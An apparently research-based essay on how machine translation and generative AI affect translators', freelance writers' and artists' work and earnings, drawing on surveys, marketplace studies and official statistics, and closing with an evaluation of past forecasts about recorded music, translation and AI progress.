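Both stages can be hard to see in revenue figures. The American translation industry's revenue fell by about 6% in real terms between 2012 and 2021. Frey describes its growth from $33.5 billion to $37 billion as an expansion, but consumer prices rose by about 18% over those years.

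Since 2023, there have been more signs of the second stage:

- In China, the industry's output fell in 2025 while the number of people working in translation grew by 0.9%, to about 6.87 million, according to figures that 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports from a translation dean's speech. Nearly 30% of translation tasks involved no human translator, and about 40% were post-editing.
- In Canada, the federal government's Translation Bureau, the main employer of the country's translators, plans to cut its workforce by 25% by 2030.
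- In Europe, Volkova (2025), in *Europe’s Language Services in Decline*, found that both revenue and employment were falling.

The Chinese output figures leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. The dean took this as a reason not to be too pessimistic, because the industry may not have shrunk. That is hardly reassuring for translators, because if clients spend as much as before but pay software companies instead, R is unchanged and c, the fraction that reaches human creators, has fallen.

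### What translators say about rates and lost work

The most quoted survey is one of the oldest. In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors and received 787 replies. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of the translators had already lost work to generative AI. Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* reports that the society still relied on this survey when it launched a campaign for human translators in June 2025, and that 43% of translators said AI had lowered their income. At least 7% must therefore have earned less without losing any work, presumably because their rates fell.

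ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) has a larger sample of 654 freelance translators and interpreters, 77% of them full-time. It scores changes from −2 for a strong decrease to +2 for a strong increase. Freelancers' activity in 2024 averaged −0.31, so decreases outweighed increases, but the score doesn't show how much anyone lost. Prices also fell, and 23% were considering quitting freelancing. Yet the share who earned enough from freelance work declined only slightly.

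The survey also covered 179 language companies, mostly small agencies that hire freelancers. Half reported that their revenue fell in 2024, by 19% on average, and 18% reported that it grew, by 16% on average. Their gross margin on translation, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as freelancers' fees, stayed at 38%. If that is right, most of the savings from cheaper translation went to clients rather than to the agencies. This may not hold for large agencies, because few of them took part and freelancers said large agencies pushed hardest for lower prices.

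*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports on a late 2025 survey to which about 2,750 members of the province's translators' association were invited. Of these, 499 started it and 175 finished. Many had lost work and were doing more post-editing, and 29% of the 197 who answered the question were thinking of leaving because of AI. British translators seem more settled. The country's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026) found that 66% expected to stay for at least five years, although only a quarter felt fairly paid for their experience.

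None of these samples is random. People who have lost work have more reason to answer a survey about AI, but those who have left the profession rarely answer one. Respondents are also mainly established translators. In Quebec, almost half had more than 20 years' experience and only 2% had less than three.

The surveys also measure machine use differently. European freelancers and agencies said they used machine translation in more than half of their work, while post-editing made up 23.5% of British translators' work on average. A translator may consult a machine's suggestion and still charge the full rate, so the European figure is a poor guide to how much work clients have moved to the lower post-editing rate.

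The pressure on prices began before generative AI. Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022* reports that 77% of freelancers surveyed were already worried about it before ChatGPT. As with British authors' incomes, some of the later fall would probably have happened without generative AI.

### Cheaper translation created demand, but mostly not for translators

People who expect automation to help translators often argue that cheaper translation will lead clients to buy much more of it. The first half of this argument is clearly true. When eBay introduced its own machine translation, most notably between English and Spanish, international sales on the affected routes rose by more than 10%. Because eBay switched the system on for particular language pairs at particular times, economists could compare those routes with others and attribute the increase to translation.

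But few eBay sellers would have paid someone to translate a listing for a second-hand camera lens. Sellers, buyers and eBay all gained, but translators got no new work from these listings. Some of the extra trade may have led to contracts or manuals that needed a professional, but in the United States any such gain was too small to prevent the overall loss of translators' jobs that Llanos-Paredes and Frey found.

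Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month (Colliander 2026, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*). At 10 cents a word, human translators would charge $100 billion a month for this work, more than twice what the whole American industry earned in 2021. Nearly all of this text is therefore translation that nobody would have bought at human prices. Only the words that clients pay a person to translate or correct count towards the break-even volume, so a forecast based on all translated words would overstate the growth in paid work.

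### Routine text, courts, hospitals and novels

The losses are greatest in routine commercial text. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) interviewed four Chinese translators, who described typical rates of 150–200 yuan per thousand characters, compared with 350–500 yuan in 2017. The earlier figure was for high-end work, so the comparison overstates the fall. Agencies also refuse to pay for repeated text, and some post-editing jobs now pay 30–40 yuan.

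One of the four, Anna, runs a company that now specialises in medical interpreting. She can charge 8,000 yuan for a day's work, up from 3,500 in 2017, and her company has recovered most of the income it lost in the pandemic. Her clients need someone who knows the field, can respond to what people say in the room and will keep it confidential. But AI subtitles have taken many small and medium-sized interpreting jobs, and the article reports that interpreting orders have fallen by 20% or more. ELIS Research reports that companies focusing on interpreting and audiovisual work are thriving. Both reports can be true if the best-paid live work is growing while machines take over ordinary meetings.

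Translation of legal and official documents has some protection because a court or immigration office may require a person to certify it. *AI Takes the Easy Translation Jobs* (Gray, 2026) reports that demand for certified translation has held up, though the data come from Protranslate, a company with an interest in selling it. The requirement keeps a translator involved, but certifying a corrected machine draft still involves less paid work than translating the whole document, unless the translator can charge separately for taking responsibility.

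Literary translators seem safer, since a good translation of a novel depends on voice as well as accuracy. But PEN America interviewed 17 translators and 20 editors for *Fairness in Publishing* and found that few literary translators were well paid to begin with. Publishers also don't treat all fiction as literature. In January 2026 Harlequin's French division, which publishes romance novels, stopped using many of its translators, according to Publishers Weekly. A forecast should put translators of prize-winning novels and translators of series romance in separate reference classes.

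Subtitling shows that creative material alone is not enough protection. It requires wit and good timing, but *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes it as one of the areas most affected by poorly paid post-editing. Some people claim there is a shortage of subtitlers, perhaps because experienced ones won't work at those rates.

Translators are usually advised to specialise, and this probably helps those who already have medical or legal knowledge. It can't help everyone, because hospitals and courts need a limited number of translators. In the 2025 European survey, fewer freelancers than the year before got most of their work from one sector.

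Newcomers may be worst off. Clients now use machines for the simple, low-paid texts on which newcomers used to learn, and want experienced translators for difficult texts. Of the 48 Quebec translators in a position to supervise students, almost half had become less willing to do so or had stopped. In stock photography, by contrast, cheap cameras made it possible for hundreds of thousands of new sellers to enter the market.

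### Which creators are in a similar position

Translation is a close precedent for creators who work on commission, whose clients want something adequate rather than distinctive, and whose names the audience never learns. They include people who write product descriptions, draw diagrams for manuals or record voice-overs for training videos. Their clients can ask them to correct a machine's draft at a lower rate, and the break-even formula applies to them with few changes.

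Translation is a poor precedent for a novelist or a singer whose audience wants that particular person's work. If a machine did half of a singer's work on a new song, fans would be paying for something different. Wedding photographers are a third case, because they work on commission, as translators do, but have to be at the wedding.

Even for the closest matches, translation may be too hopeful a precedent. A client who can't read Japanese can't tell whether a Japanese translation is right, and Colliander notes that fluent machine output makes mistakes harder to spot, so the client has a reason to keep paying a translator to check the output. An art director can see whether a machine-made picture is good enough, so she may skip the illustrator instead of hiring one to correct it.

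Translators also had more time to adjust. Ten years passed between the launch of Google Translate and the arrival of neural machine translation, and another six before large language models came into wide use. Many translators could therefore retire, specialise or change occupation gradually. Illustrators and copywriters got useful drafts from machines within about a year of 2022. A forecaster who uses translation to estimate the size of the effect should therefore expect it to arrive faster in illustration and copywriting.

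## Freelance commissions and artists' jobs since 2022

Translators' clients began by paying them less to correct machine drafts, and later published some drafts uncorrected. Copywriters, illustrators and many composers also work on commission, so their clients could do the same. *GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026), a study of valuation, inequality and adoption in the journal *Work and Occupations*, argues that generative AI challenges many people's assumption that creative work would resist automation because it depends on judgement and expression.

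Online marketplaces such as Upwork provide the earliest evidence because clients there post short jobs for freelancers around the world and can stop posting them as soon as they need less work. An employee usually has many tasks and a contract that is slow to change, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out, so an employer who needs less copywriting may keep the copywriter for years.

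### Fewer jobs on the marketplaces

Three studies compare work that AI could do with work it couldn't, before and after the software appeared. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) grouped job posts by required skills and used manual-intensive jobs as the comparison. The Decoder reports that it covered 1.4 million posts and that writing posts fell most, by about 30%. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) used more than three million posts and a finer classification. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers rather than job posts.

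| Study | Period | What it measured | Change relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2021 – July 2023 | Writing and coding posts | −21% |
| | | Image-creation posts | −17% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | January 2021 – September 2023 | Posts for work ChatGPT could replace | −24% |
| Hui and colleagues | January 2022 – April 2023 | Writers' monthly jobs and earnings | −2% and −5.2% |
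| | | Image freelancers' monthly jobs and earnings | −2.1% and −5.2% |

The much smaller Upwork figures aren't ordinary percentages. Most freelancers started no job in most months, so Hui and colleagues used a transformation that works like a logarithm but accepts zeros. With so many zeros, it understates the proportional fall in jobs. Their detailed results show that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth, and that writers who found work got 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these amount to a fall of roughly 14% (0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86), which is much closer to the other studies.

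The Upwork result also held when Hui and colleagues matched writers with freelancers in other occupations who had similar records, and when they compared each month with the same month a year earlier. Image freelancers lost about as much as writers did, although the image generators came out months before ChatGPT. A general slump in freelancing is therefore unlikely to explain the losses.

The 24% fall that Teutloff and colleagues found in job posts for replaceable work is relative to a comparison group, in which posts rose by 17% after ChatGPT's release. The number of posts for replaceable work therefore fell by about 11% (1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues give 7% because they subtract 24 from 17.

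### Short, standard jobs went first

Teutloff and colleagues sorted the posts into 116 skill groups. They classed 12 groups as substitutable, meaning that someone without expertise could use ChatGPT to do the work about as well as a freelancer. Another 59 were complementary, meaning that the work still needed an expert but ChatGPT could at least halve the expert's time. They classed the other 45 as unaffected.

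Job posts for writing "about us" pages fell by 59%, for real-estate copy by 52%, and for blog articles by 20%. Posts for fiction writing, editing and video scripts did not fall significantly. The estimates for individual types of work are less reliable than the overall figure, but the pattern makes sense because few clients care about the voice of an "about us" page. Posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled, but a copywriter probably couldn't switch to that work quickly.

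Almost all of the decline was in jobs that clients expected to last less than three weeks, where posts fell by 25%. The estimates for longer jobs were smaller and could be due to chance. A copywriter on a six-month contract was therefore much safer than one who relied on weekly assignments.

Applicants per job post rose by 22% for substitutable work, because there were fewer posts rather than more applicants. That cut an application's average chance of success by about 18%. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* also found more competition among freelancers.

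The evidence on prices is less clear. Teutloff and colleagues report no change in clients' budgets, but they estimate a 12% fall for substitutable work, which narrowly misses statistical significance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *“Generate” the Future of Work through AI*, found that demand, supply and completed transactions fell for text work, but they found no evidence of a fall in the value of each project. In 2023, then, marketplace writers mainly lost whole jobs, whereas many translators had first lost part of their pay per word.

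### Did the best freelancers lose more?

Hui and colleagues tested whether a good record protected freelancers, using six measures that included past earnings, clients' ratings of past work and hourly rate. None showed that better freelancers lost less, and most of the estimates suggested that they lost more.

Superstar theory would not predict that better freelancers lose work, because it expects the most wanted performers to gain while others lose. But ChatGPT helps a mediocre copywriter, or the client, produce something closer to a good copywriter's work, without letting the good copywriter serve a larger audience. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, cites an experiment in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15% on average and helped less experienced agents most. The better freelancers on Upwork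 may also have lost work because they charged more and didn't cut their prices much after AI arrived.

AI may also have made good freelancers harder to recognise. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examines the effects of AI-written job applications on Freelancer.com, where the average completed job paid about $335. A client hiring for a job that small has little time for interviews. If thoughtful proposals used to help clients identify careful writers, those writers lose an advantage now that every applicant can generate one.

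There is stronger evidence that a good record gave freelancers no protection than that the best freelancers lost more. For image freelancers, the extra loss among those with high past earnings is about four standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For writers' income, the extra loss is less than two standard errors from zero. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also notes that the effects on high-quality workers are not always statistically significant.

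Writers' monthly income probably fell by a further 1.7% each time past earnings were about 2.7 times higher, which is one unit on a natural logarithm scale. Hui and colleagues write that this further fall came with each additional 1% of past earnings, but that can't be right, because a writer who had earned twice as much would lose everything.

The transformation that shrank the headline figures could also exaggerate the losses of busy freelancers. Suppose one writer finds work in 50% of months and another in 5%, and AI cuts both rates by a tenth, to 45% and 4.5%. The proportional loss is the same, but the first writer's rate has fallen by 5 percentage points and the second's by only half a point. Because most months contain no job, the results of Hui and colleagues' method depend largely on the drop in percentage points, so it could show a bigger effect on the busier writer.

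Hui and colleagues collected profiles in April 2023, so their data also exclude anyone who had already closed an account. If struggling beginners left first, the remaining ones would make beginners as a group look more resilient than they were. Teutloff and colleagues cite Lysyakov and Viswanathan's study of a design marketplace, which found that less capable designers left when image generators threatened their work, while more capable ones moved to complex projects.

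Teutloff and colleagues offer a partial check, since clients state how much experience they want.

| Experience the client asked for | Substitutable work | Complementary work |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | −17% | −15% |
| Intermediate | −24% | −3% |
| Veteran | −26% | −4% |

The differences in the substitutable column could be due to chance. In the complementary column, only the fall for novices is statistically significant. Experience therefore seems to give little protection when a client can do the whole job with AI, but more when the client still needs an expert to use AI well.

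American payroll records show a similar pattern across all occupations. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) found that young workers' employment fell where AI mainly automated work and grew where it mainly assisted workers. Neither result is specific to creative jobs, but both suggest that young illustrators looking for a first staff job may be at greater risk from AI than older illustrators.

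If top freelancers did lose a larger percentage of their income than others, the top share of income would fall even though nobody gained. Suppose ten writers earn $50,000 each and 90 earn $5,000 each, so the top ten receive 53% of the total. If AI costs the top ten 15% of their income and the others 5%, the top share drops to 50%, which a forecaster who measured only inequality would record as an improvement.

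### Artists in American wage and census data

The economist Christos Makridis reached a much less alarming conclusion from official American statistics for 2017 to 2024. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to large language models. It uses a survey of employers, which covers payroll jobs, and a household survey, which also covers the self-employed.

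His exposure index approximates the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could plausibly do or help with. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gives these scores:

| Occupation | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers, directors and disc jockeys | about 0.50 |
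| Choreographers and craft artists | 0.27–0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

Makridis uses the scores only to rank occupations, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that AI will replace 70% of composers. Makridis also assumes that earnings in all the occupations would have moved together without AI.

In the employer survey, earnings grew slightly faster in the more exposed occupations, but the difference could easily be zero. In the household survey, these occupations' earnings rose modestly in 2023, but part of the gain faded in 2024. Some estimates show weaker employment growth in exposed occupations in 2023, while others don't. Hours showed a clearer response, rising from 2022 and staying higher through 2024.

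Makridis suggests that artists may be experimenting and revising more without yet being paid more for it. If so, their hourly pay has fallen while their earnings have stayed flat. For example, an animator who earns $50,000 for 2,000 hours of work makes $25 an hour. If she works 5% more hours for the same income, she makes $23.81 an hour.

But the longer hours may have little to do with AI. Hours began to rise in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until 30 November of that year. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) also cites a study of the whole American workforce that linked greater AI exposure to shorter hours. Dancers and actors have the lowest exposure scores, but the pandemic stopped much of their work, so comparing them with composers partly measures how quickly theatres recovered.

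The earnings result rules out a collapse by 2024, but probably not a moderate loss. In the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Post-ChatGPT*, Makridis said the standard errors were high and called the findings "somewhat positive". In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, he warned against reading them as reassurance, since the first losses may come through contracting and bargaining rather than wages.

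### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

Marketplace jobs are a small part of what artists earn. The average freelancer in the Upwork data made about $200 a month there. If an occupation had 100,000 people earning an average of $50,000 a year, and 10,000 of them each made $2,400 of their income on Upwork, losing every Upwork job would lower the occupation's average income by only 0.5%, too little for Makridis to detect. For the same reason, a forecaster shouldn't apply the marketplace losses to a creator's whole income. If an illustrator gets a fifth of her income from short online jobs and loses 17% of them, her income falls by 3.4%.

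Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish employment records. They found that most employers in exposed occupations had started using chatbots and that tasks had changed, but earnings and hours had not. The estimates rule out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The study covers exposed occupations in general, and Danish employees have steadier work than freelance illustrators, but its results make the small effects in American payroll data easier to believe.

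The exposure index is a poor measure of the threat to visual artists. It rates what language models can do with an occupation's tasks, but illustrators compete mainly with image generators. Teutloff and colleagues put illustration and graphic design among the unaffected skills because the first version of ChatGPT couldn't generate images, although leaving graphic design out of the comparison group hardly changed their results. Even for text, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in how much workers use AI. If the scores rank some occupations wrongly, real losses in the most threatened ones will tend to look smaller than they are.

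Official earnings figures also leave out people who have given up creative work. Employment figures should eventually show these departures, but Makridis's results on employment are the least settled. Counts of job posts avoid this problem because they measure what clients ask for, regardless of who is left to apply.

Neither kind of evidence covers the strongest models. The three marketplace studies end in 2023 and Makridis's earnings data end in 2024, and text and image software has improved greatly since. The marketplace results are good evidence that clients stopped commissioning some short, standard work almost as soon as they could do it themselves, and Makridis's data are good evidence that this had not yet affected most of what American artists earned. A forecaster can accept both findings and expect the losses to reach larger commissions as the software becomes able to handle them.

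### What artists reported in 2025 and 2026

The best recent survey of visual artists is *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), which covered 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Most were asked to prove that they were professionals, for example with a portfolio. Three-quarters made their living mainly through art.

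| Reported effect of generative AI | Share of artists |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities to earn income | 90% |
| Less job security or a less stable clientele | 75% |
| Disruption to their employment or business | 61% |
| Weaker negotiating power | 57% |
| Lower income | 54% |

Many more artists reported fewer opportunities than reported lower income. Some may have replaced the lost work or accepted jobs they would once have refused, and others may have been describing what they expected to happen. The survey didn't ask how many commissions or how much money each artist had lost, so these percentages don't show how much earnings fell.

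They also probably overstate how common the losses are. Jiang and colleagues recruited most respondents through social media, starting with the first author's contacts, and told invitees that the study was about AI's effects on work. They acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views. Ninety-nine percent of respondents disliked generative AI. More than half lived in the United States.

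Respondents' comments show that some illustrators are in a similar position to translators. One 3D artist received AI-made images from clients as a starting point for commissions, much as a translator receives a machine's draft. A third of respondents said that clients or employers now expected faster work. But many freelancers had clients who discouraged AI, often because they worried about copyright or reputation. One illustrator found that publishers strongly opposed it while advertising clients were more relaxed, so a forecaster should probably treat editorial and advertising illustration separately.

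Surveys of composers provide less evidence about commissions. *Dream machine* (2026) reports a 2026 survey by PRS for Music, a British collecting society, in which four in five music creators worried about competition from AI-made music on streaming services. Those who used AI reported higher earnings than those who didn't. AI may have raised their earnings, but busy composers also have more reason to try time-saving software. Goldmedia's *AI and Music* covers a much larger survey, with 15,073 respondents from the German and French collecting societies, but it closed in November 2023, before most composers had faced much competition from AI-made songs.

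Employers' job advertisements look healthier. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that American postings for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart. However, Adobe sells AI tools to these workers, and six months is too short to separate a trend from seasonal hiring. Advertisements for staff jobs also don't show how many clients have stopped hiring freelancers. The Dais' *The Art in Artificial Intelligence*, a Canadian report, found that people outside the creative sector increasingly use AI to make their own creative work. A café owner who once paid a freelancer $200 for a menu design may now make her own, and no survey of artists or count of vacancies will record the lost commission.

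## How well earlier forecasts held up

Most of the evidence on AI and commissions dates from 2023 or 2024, so a forecast of creators' incomes has to extrapolate well beyond the data. People have made similar forecasts since at least 1906, and most of those forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened.

The scores below cover direction, size, timing, and who gains or loses, because a forecast can be right on some of these and wrong on others. Suppose an economist predicted in 2010 that machine translation would halve translators' rates by 2015 and that agencies would keep the savings. If rates instead fell by a third by 2020 and clients kept the savings, she was right about the direction but wrong about the size, the timing, and who gained.

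### Sousa on the phonograph and the player piano

In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), the American bandleader and composer John Philip Sousa predicted, without giving a date, that machines would wipe out amateur music. He reasoned that children who could hear music without effort would stop practising, families would stop buying instruments, and music teachers would have nobody to teach, until only the machine and "the professional executant" remained.

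He was mostly wrong to expect that amateurs would lose the most. The largest documented job losses fell on professionals, the cinema musicians of the late 1920s, and there are still plenty of amateurs. He deserves some credit for also saying that the machines threatened dance orchestras and public performers.

Sousa also warned that composers might stop writing or publishing music if they continued to earn nothing from piano rolls and records. The Copyright Act of 1909 then gave them a royalty on mechanical copies. *John Philip Sousa and “The Menace of Mechanical Music”* (Warfield, 2009) argues that his article was part of a campaign for that law, and Sousa admitted that he was "swayed in part by personal interest". We therefore can't tell whether the warning was wrong or helped to prevent the outcome.

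### The musicians' union and ASCAP

The musicians' union had thought its members' employment was permanently secure. By June 1931, about half of America's theatre musicians had lost their jobs to sound films and the Depression. In *President Weber's Annual Report*, Weber (1931) told the union that it was "not always correct procedure to judge the future by the past".

Weber called it a "fallacy" that machines create new industries, and treated the car industry as an exception. His own report describes another exception, silent film. Before cinema, hardly 10% of professional musicians worked in theatres, but by the start of 1928 about a third of some 60,000 did. Silent films had created most of the jobs that sound films destroyed. Weber also claimed that each cycle of unemployment was longer and fiercer than the last, but no later American slump has been as bad as the one he was living through.

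The union was right about what its members would lose, but its advertising campaign against recorded music relied on a mistaken forecast that audiences would want live musicians back. The union had raised $1.5 million for the campaign by the end of 1928, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010). But weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, and by 1936 the campaign had clearly failed.

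ASCAP, which collected fees for songwriters and publishers, issued a brochure called *The Murder of Music*. According to a summary in the Evening Star, *How Music Is Murdered* (1933), ASCAP blamed radio and other machines for inferior songs, falling pay for composers and the near-disappearance of professional work. It reported that the number of theatre musicians fell from 19,000 in 1925 to 3,000 in 1932. The 1925 figure is close to the union's, and the number certainly fell, although sound films displaced more of these musicians than radio did.

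ASCAP was wrong that radio was ruining its members. It complained that a hit song used to last sixteen months and now lasted three. This was bad for someone who had written only one hit, but it made room for about five hits in the time one used to take. Stations were also starting to pay for songs. By 1940 ASCAP felt strong enough to demand much higher fees from them, which it would hardly have done if radio had been ruining its members.

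### Niches, concerts and the "creative apocalypse"

Some of the best-known forecasts of the 2000s were more optimistic. In *The Long Tail* (2004), *Wired* editor Chris Anderson argued that online shops with unlimited shelf space would shift demand from hits to niches. He was right that far more work would be on sale, but whether demand shifted depends on how we measure it.

OC&C estimates that the top 0.2% of tracks get 60–80% of listening. This is weaker evidence against Anderson than it seems, because 0.2% of 230 million tracks is 460,000, while a record shop with 10,000 albums of 12 songs each would have held 120,000. People now listen to many more songs than such a shop could stock, though those songs are a tiny fraction of what is available.

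The income figures are mixed as well. Spotify's 100,000th-ranked artist generates ten times as much as in 2014, which fits Anderson's account, but that is still only about $6,000 a year. Listeners and streaming services gained more from the long tail than most of the musicians in it did.

In *Bits, Bands and Books*, a 2008 column for the *New York Times*, the economist Paul Krugman predicted that digital copying would make creative work very cheap, so creators would have to earn their living from performances and extras, as the Grateful Dead did from concerts and merchandise. He thought books might end up mainly promoting their authors' paid appearances.

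Krugman's forecast described touring stars well, who already earned far more from concerts than from records. But he overestimated how far payment for the work itself would fall. Listeners returned to paying for recordings through subscriptions, and readers still buy books.

In *The Creative Apocalypse That Wasn't* (2015), Steven Johnson looked back at earlier warnings and declared them wrong. He cited employment figures that changes in definition had distorted, but he also pointed out that live music revenue had risen from $10 billion to $30 billion. Musicians' average income, he added, grew by 60% between 1999 and 2014 according to one official source, and by 25% between 2002 and 2012 according to another.

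Createquity accepted that average income had probably risen. But it noted that businesses employed fewer artists than before, and that Johnson had little evidence on how the gains were divided. It suspected that a smaller number of full-time musicians were earning more, while many others had become part-timers. Johnson may therefore have been right about the average but missed a loss for most musicians.

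### Goldman Sachs on streaming revenue

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has forecast music revenue since 2016 in a series of reports called *Music in the Air*. These forecasts are the easiest to score because they give amounts and dates. The bank does business with companies it covers, which could make its forecasts too optimistic.

In August 2017 the bank forecast that recorded-music revenue would grow from $15.7 billion in 2016 to $41 billion in 2030, according to The Music Network's *streaming to push music industry value to $41b by 2030* (2017). Steady growth towards that figure would have produced about $29 billion in 2025, but the industry took $31.7 billion. Continued growth at 2016's rate of 5.9% would have produced only $26 billion. Revenue now needs to grow by about 5.3% a year to reach $41 billion by 2030. Inflation helped, however, because American consumer prices rose by about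 a third between 2016 and 2025.

Goldman was much less accurate about where the money would come from. It forecast 847 million paying subscribers by 2030, but there were already 837 million in 2025. It also forecast $28 billion a year from subscriptions, or about $33 per subscriber. *Goldman Sachs 2026 Music Report* (Houghton, 2026) gives the 2025 figure as $17 billion, or about $20 per subscriber. Subscribers arrived sooner than Goldman expected but paid less, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

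The bank also expected physical records and downloads to bring in only $700 million combined by 2030. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Goldman Sachs sieht 76 Prozent Wachstum auf knapp 200 Milliarden Dollar Umsatz* that physical sales alone reached $5.4 billion in 2025, the most since 2013.

Goldman has revised its music forecast for 2030 many times. Bellini, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Music in the Air*, put it at $44.6 billion, and RightsTech's *Goldman Sachs* (2022) reported an increase from $45.7 billion to $53.2 billion. The bank cut it to $50.1 billion in 2023, partly because the dollar had strengthened, according to Radio X's *Why Goldman Sachs Revised Its Forecasts for Music's Future* (2023). The forecast then fell to $49.5 billion, as reported in Music Week's *Music In The Air 2024* (2024), and next to $43.4 billion, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Emerging markets,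 superfans, and price rises* (2025).

In October 2026 Goldman forecast $56.1 billion for 2035. If growth is steady, that implies about $42 billion in 2030, which is close to Goldman's original forecast before nine years of revisions.

At least one revision probably made a forecast less accurate. In May 2020, early in the pandemic, Goldman cut its forecast of 2023 revenue from $29.9 billion to $26.7 billion. Actual revenue was about $28.7 billion, so the old forecast was about 4% too high and the new one about 7% too low.

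The bank's one-year forecasts have been mixed:

| | Forecast growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded music, 2024 | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| Recorded music, 2025 | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Live music, 2025 | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| Whole market, 2025 | 7.7% | 4.4% |

Goldman Sachs's June 2025 recorded-music forecast for that year was close in dollars, at $31.4 billion against an actual $31.7 billion, but the year was almost half over when Goldman made it. According to Magnetic Magazine's *Slower Streaming Growth Prompts Goldman Sachs to Revise Music Projections* (2025), Goldman had previously forecast $33.9 billion. That was about 7% too high.

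The live-music forecast also looks more accurate for total revenue than for growth. Goldman forecast $38.2 billion for 2025, and Houghton gives the actual figure as $37.4 billion, a miss of 2%. But Goldman had started from an estimate of $34.6 billion for 2024. If revenue then grew by just 0.5% to reach $37.4 billion, the 2024 estimate must since have been raised to about $37.2 billion, and that revision accounts for most of the forecast's apparent accuracy.

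The growth figure for recorded music in 2025 depends on whose count is used. IFPI, whose totals Goldman uses, found growth of 6.4%. MIDiA Research's *Global recorded music revenues up 9.4% in 2025* includes record companies' income from merchandise, concerts and brand deals. By that count, Goldman's forecast of 5.8% was much too low.

### When machines would match translators

On 7 January 1954 an IBM computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of scientists and government officials, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who led the work, predicted in IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), that in five years, or perhaps three, machine translation in important fields of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact".

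Dostert was more careful than that quotation might suggest. He said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in one end of a machine and take an English one out the other. But he also estimated that about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature. Plumb (1954) reported in the *New York Times* that IBM expected to build a dedicated translating machine within three to five years. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) concludes that the small demonstration raised expectations of high-quality translation in the near future.

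Dostert correctly predicted that machines would translate, but their widespread use came about half a century later than he expected. The systems that became widely used learned from huge numbers of translated sentences rather than from a list of rules, so the success of six rules on chosen sentences was little help in predicting how long the rest of the problem would take.

Later experts were much closer. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016, whose combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at translation by 2024. That date was about right for much commercial work, since many clients were by then using machines for routine text, although courts, hospitals and literary publishers still wanted people.

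Experts became more pessimistic while translation software was improving quickly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median respondent expected an even chance of human-level translation within ten years. Only nine people in that group answered the question, and their estimates ranged from one year to 200.

Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to write a bestseller by 2049, which was probably too late. A self-published novel with substantial AI text has already sold more than 80,000 copies in a year. A person directed the writing and marketing, so whether the novel counts depends on how much human help the forecast allows.

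None of these forecasts covered translators' earnings, though official job projections came closer to doing so. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs for translators and interpreters would grow by 46% between 2012 and 2022, but they grew by far less. Machine translation may explain part of the gap, since Frey estimates that it prevented about 28,000 new jobs.

### Forecasts of AI since 2025

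Recent forecasts of what AI can do have mostly underestimated progress, as the 2019 survey did and Dostert did not. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

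The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. In August 2025, Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

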